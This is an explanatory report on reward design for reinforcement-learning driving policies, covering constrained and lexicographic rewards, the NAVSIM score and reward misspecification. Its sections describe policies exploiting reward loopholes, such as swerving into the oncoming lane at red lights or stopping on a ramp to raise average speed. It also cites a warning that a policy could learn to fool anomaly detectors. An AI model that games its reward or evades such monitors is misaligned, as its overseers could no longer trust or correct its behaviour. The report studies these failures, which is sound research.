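The easiest explanation is that one reward term is faulty. People want cars to stay out of the junction on red, but the term measures contact with a painted line. It even gives a car a higher score for running the light on the wrong side of the road than in the correct lane. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, which would correct the mismatch regardless of the other weights.

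It also fits the definition of an interaction. The red-light term alone gives the car no reason to pass round the line, because waiting scores just as well. With only the waypoint reward, the car would run the light but have no reason to leave its lane. The lane terms favour staying in lane. Passing round the line scores highest only when the terms are added together. The red-light term discouraged the car from running the light in its own lane, and so led it into the oncoming lane.

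The faulty-term diagnosis is more useful to an engineer. A heavier lane penalty would make this loophole less attractive, but it would also discourage the car from moving out to pass a parked van, and the detour would still be worthwhile at a long enough red light. Longer training would not reliably fix the problem either, because if passing round the line has the highest return, a better learner will do it more consistently.

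Gigaflow committed hardly any red-light violations in CARLA, although Sisask and colleagues believe it modelled traffic lights in much the same way. Patience may explain part of the difference. By the earlier calculation, waiting is the better choice for a Gigaflow agent with 4 points still to earn, because it loses about 0.13 by waiting 10 seconds but can lose 0.28 by spending one second in the oncoming lane at 10 m/s.

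### Rules that no term rewards

The Tartu reward has no term for stop signs because the city's map does not distinguish them from the much more common yield signs, and the researchers did not want the car to stop at every yield sign. They watched 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62 per cent, there was no other vehicle to give way to. In 24 per cent, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 per cent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

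The researchers also built 63 scenes in which two cars would collide at a junction or roundabout if neither slowed down. The learned policy drove both cars, and they never collided. But the car on the main road, which had priority, gave way in 59 per cent of cases. When the researchers hid the yield line from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scene. The policy had learned a way to avoid collisions that had little to do with the traffic code. A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait, so a convention that works between copies of the policy could be dangerous in traffic that includes human drivers.

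The car stopped for a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk in 39 per cent of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14 per cent, drove behind them in 71 per cent and cut across in front of them in 15 per cent. The reward has no term for a pedestrian's right of way, so training teaches the policy to avoid hitting people but not to let them go first. Knox and colleagues would call this a missing outcome. More practice can teach a policy to earn its existing rewards more reliably, but it cannot teach a preference that the reward leaves out.

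### Collisions and the collision weight

Sisask and colleagues recorded how driving varied with the reward weights during the last tenth of the Transformer's training. Drivers with a low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but above a weight of about 0.25, a quarter of the maximum, a higher penalty made no visible difference. A driver gains so little by running off the road that a modest penalty is enough to deter it. This fits the view that precise weights matter less once the policy drives well.

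In 49 per cent of collisions, at least one driver had a collision weight below 0.1, compared with the 19 per cent expected by chance. Pairs in which both drivers had a weight that low made up 1 per cent of all pairs but 8 per cent of collisions. If one driver was reckless, the other's weight made little difference, perhaps because a careful driver can do only so much to avoid a collision. Reckless drivers give the policy useful practice in self-play, but a low enough collision weight still produces dangerous driving after a great deal of training.

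### What separates the two systems

Gigaflow and the Tartu networks differ in too many ways besides the breadth of their training for the gap between them to prove that broad training makes a plain sum safe.

| | Gigaflow | Tartu |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | about 6 million parameters | about 0.6 million |
| Driving experience | about 9,500 years | 630 years for one network, 57 for the Transformer |
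| Training maps | 128 distorted versions of 8 CARLA maps | one real city |
| Longest training drive | 6 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Hardware | 8 GPUs for under 10 days | 1 newer GPU for 8 to 10 days |

The maps alone could account for some of the difference in CARLA. The Tartu networks sometimes stopped halfway through tight turns there, and Sisask and colleagues suspect their training had included no such turns. The amount of experience does not explain everything either, since the Transformer had driven for less than a tenth as long as the other Tartu network yet hit fewer vehicles on all three sets of CARLA routes.

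*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) is a closer test of Gigaflow's recipe. It used a similar summed reward with random weights, a network of about 3.5 million parameters, and maps of real roads. It also added scripted road users, such as parked cars, roadworks, crash scenes and jaywalking pedestrians, partly because self-play between identical drivers can lead to artificial habits. The resulting policy scored 94.19 on the nuPlan benchmark, compared with 93.8 for Gigaflow and 90.60 for the policy that Jaeger and colleagues trained on their simpler reward. The training runs differ too much for these scores to show which reward is better, but they do show that a leading policy can be trained on a summed reward.

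Wu and colleagues also tested the policy on InterPlan, a benchmark of 80 unusual scenes such as accident sites and blocked lanes. It scored 70.87, and the next best planner in their comparison scored 63.66. On a larger set of 335 such scenes, its lowest component score was 67.1 out of 100, for progress along the route. It scored 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions, which implies that it caused a collision in roughly one scene in 20. The policy still found rare situations much harder than ordinary traffic, even though it had practised many of them.

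Self-play may not be essential. *DriveZero* (2026) compares training one car among replayed and rule-based traffic with training in which up to ten surrounding vehicles also use the learning policy. It reports similar average scores on six evaluations and no consistent advantage for self-play, although the self-play versions trained for twice as many updates. Ten vehicles is far fewer than Gigaflow's 150, so the comparison does not rule out a benefit at larger scale.

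### Hurried driving and 30 minutes of human data

Self-play with a bare reward produces aggressive driving. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, gave their agents 1 point for reaching a goal and deducted 1 for a collision or for leaving the road, with no random weights or other deliberate variety. After the equivalent of about 63 years of driving, the policy reached its goals almost every time, but it drove very fast, threaded through narrow gaps, cut in, and followed other cars more closely than people do.

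They attribute the hurry to discounting, which makes the same point worth more if the car earns it sooner. Human drivers usually want to arrive on time, not as early as possible. The reward also has no term for following distance or for frightening other drivers, so the car loses nothing for a near miss. In self-play, the other car has learned to cope with such driving, but a person might not be able to.

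To correct this, Cornelisse and colleagues first trained a second network to imitate as little as 30 minutes of recorded human driving. They then froze it and repeated the self-play training with a penalty for choosing actions with very different probabilities from the imitator's:

training loss = PPO loss + λ × difference from the imitator

λ sets how strongly the policy is kept close to the imitator, but the policy can still depart from it when another action earns enough reward. Both policies were tested in 10,000 new scenes in which the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

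| | Self-play alone | With human data |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% of scenes | 0.7% with 30 minutes, 0.6% with 3 hours |
| Average length of a drive | 38 steps | 64 steps |
| Collisions with a speed change above 15 mph | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| Largest speed change in a collision | 14.8 m/s | 7.4 m/s |

The policy trained with human data drove less hurriedly, left more space and gave way at junctions. It crashed less often, and its crashes were much less severe. But the share of scenes in which the car left the road rose from 0.6 per cent to 1.4 per cent with 30 minutes of data. In the 200 most difficult scenes, at-fault collisions remained at 2.1 to 2.8 per cent even with human data. The replayed road users could not react to the car, so the test provides little evidence of how people would respond to it.

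These results do not contradict Gigaflow's, because this policy had neither random weights nor a comfort term. They do raise doubts about how simple Gigaflow's reward is. Two papers that share an author, Eugene Vinitsky, describe that reward differently. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call it minimalistic, while Cornelisse and colleagues cite its nine individually tuned terms as an example of laborious reward engineering.

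The remedy keeps the sum and adds a term to the training objective. This term can discourage tailgating and cutting in without anyone having to define them, as long as the recorded drivers avoid them. It introduces another weight, λ, which someone has to choose.

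## The view that safety should not be one term in a sum

A summed reward lets a driving agent trade collisions off against other goals. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argue that no collision penalty works for a car that must almost never crash. A small penalty does too little to prevent rare accidents, and a penalty large enough to prevent them makes the return too noisy to learn from. They therefore take safety out of the reward. Other researchers keep safety in the training. Some replace the plain sum with a limit on collisions, an order of priority or a product, while others keep the sum but give it a more informative safety term.

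### Why rare accidents are hard to learn from

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the example of a car learning to overtake. An ordinary drive scores between −1 and 1, and a drive with an accident scores −r. If accidents happen with probability p, they lower the expected return by p × r.

Suppose people will accept one accident in a million drives. At that rate, a penalty of 1,000 points lowers the expected return by only 0.001, and a reckless policy can make up for that by completing slightly more overtakes. For accidents to matter as much as the rest of the reward, the accident probability p times the penalty r must be at least about 1, so r must be at least about 1/p, or a million points. In the earlier braking example, the required collision penalty grew in the same way when the hazard became less likely.

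The variance of the return measures how noisy it is. It equals the average of the squared returns minus the square of the average return. Accidents alone contribute pr² to the first part, and the average return is never further below zero than pr + (1 − p), so

variance ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

If p is one in a million and r is a million, the first part of the variance is 1,000,000 and the second is about 4. The standard deviation is about 1,000 points, even though all but one drive in a million score between −1 and 1. Setting r to 1/p makes pr² equal to 1/p, so the variance becomes ten times larger when accidents become ten times rarer.

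An engineer would need about 100 million drives to estimate this policy's average return with a standard error of 0.1, but only 100 if accidents were impossible. Learning is harder still, because the algorithm has to work out how the average changes with the policy. A common remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected return, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate. The algorithm would see only one accident per million drives on average, and they suggest a target rate of one in a billion.

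Large-scale simulation has weakened this argument since 2016. An untrained policy crashes constantly, so it can learn most of what prevents crashes while they are still common. Gigaflow's policy learned to drive carefully with collision penalties of only a few points, probably because good driving scored well on every term. The argument still applies to hazards that are rare even early in training and that the car can avoid only by giving up time or comfort.

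### Hard constraints outside the learned part

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues split the policy in two. A neural network learns to choose what they call Desires: a target speed, a position across the road and, for each nearby vehicle, whether to give way, go first or keep a distance. A conventional planner, which does not learn, then searches for the path that best fits those choices. It rejects any path that leaves the road or comes close to where it predicts another vehicle will be at about the same time.

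The planner still adds up weighted costs for speed, position and the other vehicles, but it compares them only among paths that pass the safety checks. No gain in progress or comfort can therefore outweigh a failure in anything the checks cover. The network's reward also no longer needs a million-point penalty.

The checks can still miss some dangers. The planner relies on predictions, which may not anticipate a pedestrian stepping out. In the experiments, each path covered only one second. A car travelling at 16 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² needs two seconds to stop, so a path could be clear for its full length and still leave a crash unavoidable. More pessimistic predictions would help, but in dense traffic the car might then never find an acceptable gap.

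The researchers tested the system on a double merge, where cars join from both sides and some must cross to the opposite side within a short distance. They trained the network first to imitate human drivers and then in simulation. Because the work relied on proprietary software, they call it a demonstration and leave comparisons with other methods for later. It therefore provides no evidence about accident rates.

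### A limit on collisions

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit on collisions instead of a price. Let J_r(π) be the expected return from progress, comfort and so on, J_c(π) the expected collision cost, and d the limit. The task is to maximise J_r(π) while keeping J_c(π) at or below d. According to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), the most common method is to combine the two in a Lagrangian:

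L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

Training adjusts the policy to raise L and adjusts the multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, to lower it. The multiplier therefore goes up when collisions exceed the limit and down when they fall below it.

For any given λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the policy maximises J_r(π) − λJ_c(π), a weighted sum with λ as the collision penalty. But the designer chooses the acceptable collision cost rather than the weight, which is found during training.

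An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two policies under a cost limit of 8. One has a return of 90 and a cost of 12, and the other has a return of 70 and a cost of 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning selects the first policy, which breaks the limit. Under the Lagrangian, λ rises until the second scores higher, which happens when

70 − 5λ > 90 − 12λ, or λ > 2.86

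Limiting the collision rate this way removes many of the faults that Knox and colleagues would blame on a wrong weight. If an engineer doubles the comfort penalty and the car starts to take more risks, λ rises until the collision rate returns to the limit. People may also find it easier to state an acceptable accident rate than to decide how many points to deduct for an accident.

However, the limit applies only to the average. A car that follows the first policy on three drives in seven and the second on the rest has an average cost of exactly 8 and an average return of 78.6. That return is higher than the second policy's alone, so the best solution within the limit is to drive recklessly on three trips in seven.

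*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes two methods that act on individual situations. One learns a separate λ for each situation. The other adds a safety layer, which replaces a risky action with the nearest one that a learned model predicts will stay within the limit. This layer resembles the planner of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, except that its safety check is learned and may be wrong.

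The Lagrangian does not solve the problem of rare accidents either. If the limit is one accident in a million drives, the algorithm needs millions of drives to estimate whether a policy exceeds it. λ may also have to rise to around a million, and the policy can exceed the limit in the meantime.

How λ changes during training also matters. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) includes a case study in which a simulated car earns reward for driving round a circle. The standard method earned the most reward, but the car's path stretched into an ellipse. A PID version, which also accounts for past violations and how fast the level of violation is changing, was better at keeping the car out of the unsafe area outside the circle.

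If the limit on collisions were zero, λ could keep growing for as long as any collisions occurred. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is not about driving, uses a limit of zero and caps λ. Once λ reaches the cap, it acts as an ordinary fixed penalty, so the designer is again choosing the size of the penalty.

Constraints can also conflict. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) gives the example of a toy car that learns by copying an expert. One constraint limits acceleration, including braking, and another keeps the car a safe distance from pedestrians. With only the acceleration limit, the car obeyed it but hit more pedestrians than the expert did, because it could not brake hard enough. When training gave both constraints the same kind of penalty, the car broke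 both, though less than the expert did. If a pedestrian steps out late, no action satisfies both constraints, so someone has to decide which matters more.

### An order of priority

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, make that decision explicit in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rulebook is a ranked set of rules, each of which assigns a number to how badly an outcome breaks it. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less badly.

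In a two-rule example, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle. It can either stay in its lane and hit the obstacle or cross a double solid line into an empty lane.

| Path | Collision rule (ranked first) | Double-line rule (ranked second) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | broken | kept |
| Cross the line | kept | broken |

Under the rulebook, crossing the line is better than a collision because it keeps the higher-ranked rule, regardless of how light the impact would be or how long the car would spend across the line. A weighted sum could give the opposite answer if the impact were light enough or the crossing long enough.

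Giving every rule its own rank produces a lexicographic order, like that of words in a dictionary, where the second rule matters only if the first is tied. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), a theoretical paper, notes that no single number can represent such an order in general. Some methods approximate it; for example, *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) optimises a fully ranked rulebook through a single score with an adjustable parameter.

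A priority order prevents large gains on minor rules from outweighing a breach of a major one, but the order itself may be wrong. Another of Censi and colleagues' examples resembles the delivery van that half blocks the lane. The highest rule is not to get stuck and the lowest is to keep the path short, with rules about staying in lane and keeping clear of the obstacle in between. Waiting behind the obstacle therefore ranks last, whichever middle rule is higher. The car moves over if clearance ranks above lane keeping, but squeezes past within its lane if the two are reversed. Squeezing past is the dangerous choice, and the car makes it even though each rule is sensible and nothing is added up.

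Rules about fault raise a similar problem. In a variation on the double-line example, an oncoming vehicle occupies the other lane, so both paths end in a collision. Censi and colleagues give avoiding collisions that are the car's fault priority over avoiding other collisions, so the car stays in its lane. Under the same ranking, the car would choose a severe collision caused by someone else over a minor one that was its own fault.

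Censi and colleagues also let designers combine rules of equal rank with a weighted sum. Any trade-offs between those rules therefore remain.

Strict priorities can make a learning agent far too cautious. Setting off almost always carries slightly more risk than staying parked, so a policy that puts collision risk strictly first may never move. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, a driving paper with the same main title as the theoretical one, that even a negligible gain in clearance could outweigh substantial progress. Errors in the network's estimates make this worse, because a random difference on the highest-priority rule would determine the agent's choice.

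The method therefore treats actions that score nearly the same as tied. For each possible action and each reward term, the network predicts a whole distribution of returns, so it represents bad outcomes as well as the average. The algorithm starts with the most important term and discards actions that are worse than the best one by more than a set tolerance. Lower-ranked terms then decide among the actions that remain. In CARLA, the resulting agent had fewer collisions, left the road less often and completed more drives than two similar agents trained on a single combined reward.

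The tolerance reintroduces a limited trade-off. The car may accept a small extra risk for more progress at one step and again at the next, and these risks could add up if the tolerance is too large. With too small a tolerance, the car may stay parked. The designer no longer has to decide how much progress makes up for a given risk, but does have to decide how much extra risk is small enough to ignore.

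### Multiplying instead of adding

Jaeger and colleagues use multiplication to keep lesser faults from outweighing progress. Their policy, CaRL, earns

reward = progress × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

at each step. Progress is the percentage of the route that the car has just covered. Each factor p is 1 if the car commits no fault of that kind and smaller if it does:

| Fault | Factor |
|---|---|
| Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
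| Straying from the lane centre | falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Speeding | falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Being on course for a collision within a second | 0.5 |
| Exceeding comfort limits | 1 minus one twelfth for each of six limits |

Collisions and other serious faults, such as leaving the road or ignoring a stop sign, end the drive. The terminal penalty T is 1 point for a collision or running a red light and zero otherwise.

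Jaeger and colleagues base the design on three principles:

1. The total reward is finite. A full route is worth 100 points, so a car cannot keep earning by waiting at traffic lights.
2. The reward specifies what to do, not how to do it, and uses no rule-based planner to calculate a desired speed or position.
3. The best possible policy under the reward is also the best possible policy under the benchmark's score.

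The reward follows the second principle only loosely, because it favours the lane centre. Jaeger and colleagues included that factor because cars trained without it ignored lanes and drove anywhere on the road.

Multiplying the reward terms removes one cause of freezing. No step can score below zero until the drive ends, so an unskilled agent never loses points just by moving. A car also cannot make up for a lack of progress by being comfortable or well centred.

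But the reward gives an agent less guidance early in training. In the earlier batch-size experiment, it did worse than Roach's summed reward when mini-batches were small. Jaeger and colleagues trained CaRL for 300 million steps, using eight GPUs for a week. Its Driving Score was 64, compared with 22 for Roach, and it hit other vehicles about a seventh as often. Roach had trained for only 10 million steps, so the reward alone does not explain the gap. A rule-based planner scored 73, helped by advance information about the hazards in each scenario.

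When the researchers moved CaRL to the nuPlan simulator, they found that the reward encouraged aggressive driving: policies pursued short-term progress and put less emphasis on avoiding collisions. Each nuPlan scene lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early, and a car that has finished has no more progress to earn and little to lose by crashing. To correct this, the researchers scaled the original reward down to 40 per cent and added another term to the sum, a survival bonus worth 60 points over a full scene.

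The bonus helps because it increases the reward the car would lose by crashing. Suppose a car is halfway through both its route and its scene when it passes a pedestrian standing at the kerb. The collision forecast assumes constant speeds, so it detects no danger. Braking sharply would exceed two comfort limits, which in nuPlan reduces the reward for all later progress by a sixth.

| Points at stake, ignoring discounting | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
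|---|---|---|
| Lost by braking sharply | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| Lost in a collision | 51 | 50.4 |
| Collision risk above which braking scores higher | about 16% | about 7% |

The comfort factor can still discourage braking for a hazard. Because the terms are multiplied, the car loses only a share of its reward for progress, but that loss can outweigh the gain from a small reduction in collision risk.

*Beyond Policy Support* also multiplies progress by quality factors, but most of them cannot fall below 0.1. This gives an agent early in training a reason to move, but a dangerous step can still earn a tenth of its progress reward. The reward then subtracts separate penalties for near-collisions and for nearly leaving the road, so it combines a product with a sum.

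### The trade-off inside the NAVSIM score

NAVSIM, a benchmark that tests short driving plans against recorded traffic, also combines multiplication and addition. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, write its score as

NC × DAC × (5EP + 5TTC + 2C) / 12

NC stands for causing no collision and DAC for staying on the drivable area. Inside the brackets, EP measures progress, TTC whether the plan keeps a safe time to collision, and C comfort. Each ranges from 0 to 1. Some researchers also use this score as a training reward.

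If NC or DAC is zero, the whole score is zero, and no amount of progress can compensate. But among plans that avoid collisions, stay on the drivable area and are fully comfortable, one with full progress that fails the time-to-collision check scores

(5 × 1 + 5 × 0 + 2 × 1) / 12 = 7/12

and one with no progress that passes it scores

(5 × 0 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 12 = 7/12

The trade-off between progress and safety remains inside the brackets. A planner that is unsure what other road users will do can accept up to ten percentage points more risk of failing the check in exchange for ten percentage points more progress.

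The multiplied terms also protect less against collisions when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a cautious plan has 0.8 progress, passes every check and cannot crash. It scores 11/12, or about 0.917. A bolder plan with 0.9 progress scores about 0.958 if it passes every check and zero if it causes a collision. The bolder plan has the higher expected score as long as its collision risk is below about 4.3 per cent. A collision removes the whole score for that scene, but the penalty is still small because the scene covers only a few seconds of driving.

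The planner DriveSTA, from Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, outscores the recorded human driver on this benchmark:

| Component, out of 100 | Human driver | DriveSTA |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| Drivable area | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| Time to collision | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 92.9 |
| Comfort | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Overall | 94.8 | 95.1 |

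DriveSTA scores lower than the human driver on all three safety measures, but its total is higher because it makes more progress. With more training data, its overall score rises to 95.6. The comparison probably favours the human, because the recorded traffic reacted to that person's driving and cannot react to a different plan. Even so, someone choosing by overall score would pick DriveSTA, which caused more collisions.

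Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, so the two methods differ most when a factor reaches zero. In training, Shang and colleagues use a weighted sum of two logarithms, one of a plan's NAVSIM score and the other of its similarity to the human driver's plan. A plan with a NAVSIM score of zero then gets a total of minus infinity, however closely it resembles the human driver's. Among plans with scores above zero, a higher value on one measure can still offset a lower value on the other.

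### A better safety term within the sum

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, keep the weighted sum but change what the safety term measures. A collision penalty doesn't penalise the risky driving before a crash, so their reward also deducts points for getting too close to other vehicles and obstacles. Because near misses are much more common than crashes, the policy gets feedback more often, which should ease the problem of rare accidents.

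The safe distance depends on speed and comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of worst-case formulas that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published after their 2016 paper. For a car following another, the assumed worst case is that the leader brakes at 8 m/s² while the follower accelerates for 0.3 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s². If both are travelling at 6 m/s, the follower should leave about 7.4 metres. The penalty is largest when a collision is unavoidable and shrinks towards zero beyond the safe distance.

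Abouelazm and colleagues also put the terms on a common scale, so that a change of units cannot alter their importance. Each term's priority level then sets its weight. Progress and risk each have a weight of 1, driving style 0.25 and comfort 0.0625. The drive ends when the car collides, leaves the road or arrives, and these events have much larger values, up to 50 points. Comfort is therefore unlikely to outweigh safety, but progress and risk can still cancel out. A step at top speed with the largest risk penalty earns 1 − 1 = 0 from those two terms, the same as standing still with no risk penalty.

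They tested the reward at junctions without traffic lights in CARLA. The table compares the full reward with a version without the risk term. Density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

| Traffic density | Collisions, without and with the risk term | Left the road, without and with the risk term | Reached the goal, without and with the risk term |
|---|---|---|---|
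| 0.5 | 35.5% and 19.6% | 0.2% and 7.3% | 64.0% and 73.1% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% and 30.5% | 0.1% and 8.9% | 45.5% and 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% and 38.8% | 0.0% and 12.8% | 36.3% and 48.4% |

Abouelazm and colleagues report that collision rates fell by 21 per cent on average, but their table shows a fall of 21 percentage points, which is a relative reduction of about 42 per cent. The risk term did not make the car noticeably more timid, since it reached its goal more often and hardly ever ran out of time. The policies still drove poorly, and the study compared the reward only with simpler versions of itself.

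An increase in cars leaving the road offset nearly half of the reduction in collisions, which the researchers describe as a necessary trade-off. The reward weights may explain the increase. Moving a full lane width off centre loses at most 0.125 points per step, while the risk penalty can reach 1, so the car gains reward by edging away from other vehicles and leaves the road if it misjudges the edge.

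Leaving the road loses the car 50 points, as much as a collision at top speed and more than a slower collision. The reward gives the car little reason to drive off the road on purpose, so the problem seems to come more from an interaction during training than from one in the objective. If so, longer training should reduce it.

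## Whether stronger optimisation makes the problem worse

If the policy with the highest return is unsafe, a better learning method will find it more reliably. If that policy is safe but learning has stalled on a bad one, a better method may find the safe one. More computing power could therefore make a car more dangerous in the first case and safer in the second. Experiments support both possibilities, but they differ in so many ways that their results are hard to compare.

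### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran one of the first systematic tests. They used four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars in motorway traffic, setting COVID restrictions for a population modelled on Austin, Texas, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task they wrote down a true reward, which stood for what people want, and trained agents on altered versions of it. They altered the rewards in three ways:

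- Misweighting keeps the right terms but changes their relative importance.
- An ontological error measures the wrong thing, such as average speed instead of journey time.
- A scope error measures the right thing in too small an area, such as only the road near a junction.

Their main experiment varied the size of the neural networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the task.

| Task | Change to the reward | Kind | Did true reward fall as networks grew? |
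|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Health cost too small | Misweighting | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
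| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes, gradually |

They also tested three other ways of making an agent more capable, each on one task. In Riverraid, they trained an agent for longer with a reward that put too little weight on smooth movement. The true reward rose at first and then fell, although larger networks had caused no such drop under the same reward. In traffic, they let the policy choose its acceleration more precisely. The training reward barely changed, but the true reward fell. In the COVID task, they gave the policy better information about infections by increasing the amount of random testing, and the true reward tended to fall slightly.

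A lower true reward does not always mean someone is worse off. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. This counted as a failure because Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient who wanted the cheapest treatment. When Laidlaw and colleagues reused the task in *Correlated Proxies*, they made health the true reward and put the cost of insulin in the training reward.

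### The car that would not merge

The sudden drops, which Pan and colleagues call phase transitions, came with a change in behaviour. Their clearest example is a motorway on-ramp. The true reward penalises long average journey times and strong acceleration. The altered reward keeps the acceleration penalty but replaces the journey-time term with the average speed of all the cars. The paper does not list the weights on these terms.

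Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the cars already on the motorway. Larger networks instead stopped their cars on the ramp. This let the motorway traffic flow freely and raised the average speed, but the people in the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 m/s and one car is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone then travels at 28 m/s, the average speed is 28. If it stops on the ramp, the average is

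(20 × 30 + 0) / 21 = 28.6

and stopping scores higher. With 20 cars on the motorway, stopping pays whenever merging would slow the traffic by more than about 1.4 m/s. With only five cars, merging would have to slow them by more than 5 m/s. The loophole is therefore most attractive in heavy traffic.

The stopping comes more from a faulty term than from an interaction between terms. An average-speed reward favours stopping the car even with no other terms, and the acceleration penalty does not discourage this, since a stationary car does not accelerate and spares other cars from braking. The lane-change case is closer to this report's question, because its terms were right and only a weight was wrong.

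The experiment also provides little evidence about crashes. A car parked on a ramp is a hazard to drivers coming up behind it, but the true reward includes only journey time and acceleration, so the drop in true reward measures delay and rough driving.

Later merging systems include terms that would reduce the reward for this behaviour. *Z-Merge* (2025) penalises queues and cars stuck in the acceleration lane, with the penalty for stuck cars growing as they near the end of the lane. *Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which controls the flow of cars from a ramp, rewards speed on the motorway but deducts up to 1 point for the length of the ramp queue. A much heavier penalty starts once the ramp is 90 per cent full. A policy could still keep the ramp just below that level if doing so raised the other terms by more than 0.9 points.

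### Catching the change in behaviour

A sudden shift is hard to predict from smaller versions of the same system, so Pan and colleagues tested whether software could detect it without access to the true reward. Their detectors compare a new policy with a trusted one, a small or medium-sized network that people have checked. At regular intervals during a simulated run, they calculate how differently the two policies would act in the same situation. The new policy's anomaly score is either the average or the range of these differences.

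The table shows how often each detector gave a problematic policy a higher score than an acceptable one. Guessing would do so 50 per cent of the time. Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger are standard measures of the difference between probability distributions.

| Task and error | Problematic policies | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighting | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
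| Merge, scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, average speed | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one task, and both averages were little better than guessing on the car that would not merge. The percentages are imprecise because there were so few policies. One of the researchers labelled the policies by comparing their true rewards and left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made detection easier.

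The method needs a trusted policy that drives acceptably. For the merge with average speed, the trusted network had a single hidden layer of four units. A policy that small would be of little use in a city, and a larger trusted policy might already have the fault. Pan and colleagues also warn that a policy trained to avoid setting off the detector may learn to fool it.

### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

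A reward that is good enough to guide early training can lead to a bad policy later. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps discounted. The possible policies form a shape with flat sides and corners. Each reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's return depends on how far it lies in that direction.

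A simplified example has only two scores, progress and caution. Neither can be negative, and their sum cannot exceed 10. The training reward weights progress twice as heavily as caution, while people would do the reverse.

| Stage of training | Progress | Caution | Training reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Reaching the limit | 6 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| Best policy for the training reward | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

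At first the policy can improve on both scores, so both rewards rise. Once the scores add up to 10, it can gain more training reward only by giving up caution for progress, and the true reward falls. If the true reward instead gave progress a weight of 3 and caution a weight of 2, it would keep rising to the end, even though the training weights would still be wrong.

To see how common such drops are, Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 tests with randomly generated pairs of rewards in small artificial environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems, none of which involved traffic. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the tests. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate of the risk for a driving reward. They calculated the policies by a method that does not get stuck as neural network training can, so their result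 concerns faults in the objective.

Their central result is a rule for stopping in time. The designer must first choose an angle θ that is at least as large as the angle between the training reward and the true reward. Training should stop when

gain in training return / distance moved < sin θ × steepest possible gain

where the distance is between successive policies in the geometric space. In the example, the angle is about 37 degrees and the steepest possible gain is 2.24 points per unit of distance, so the threshold is 1.34. The policy gains 2.24 per unit on the way to the limit and 0.71 along it. The rule therefore stops training at the limit, where the true reward is 14.

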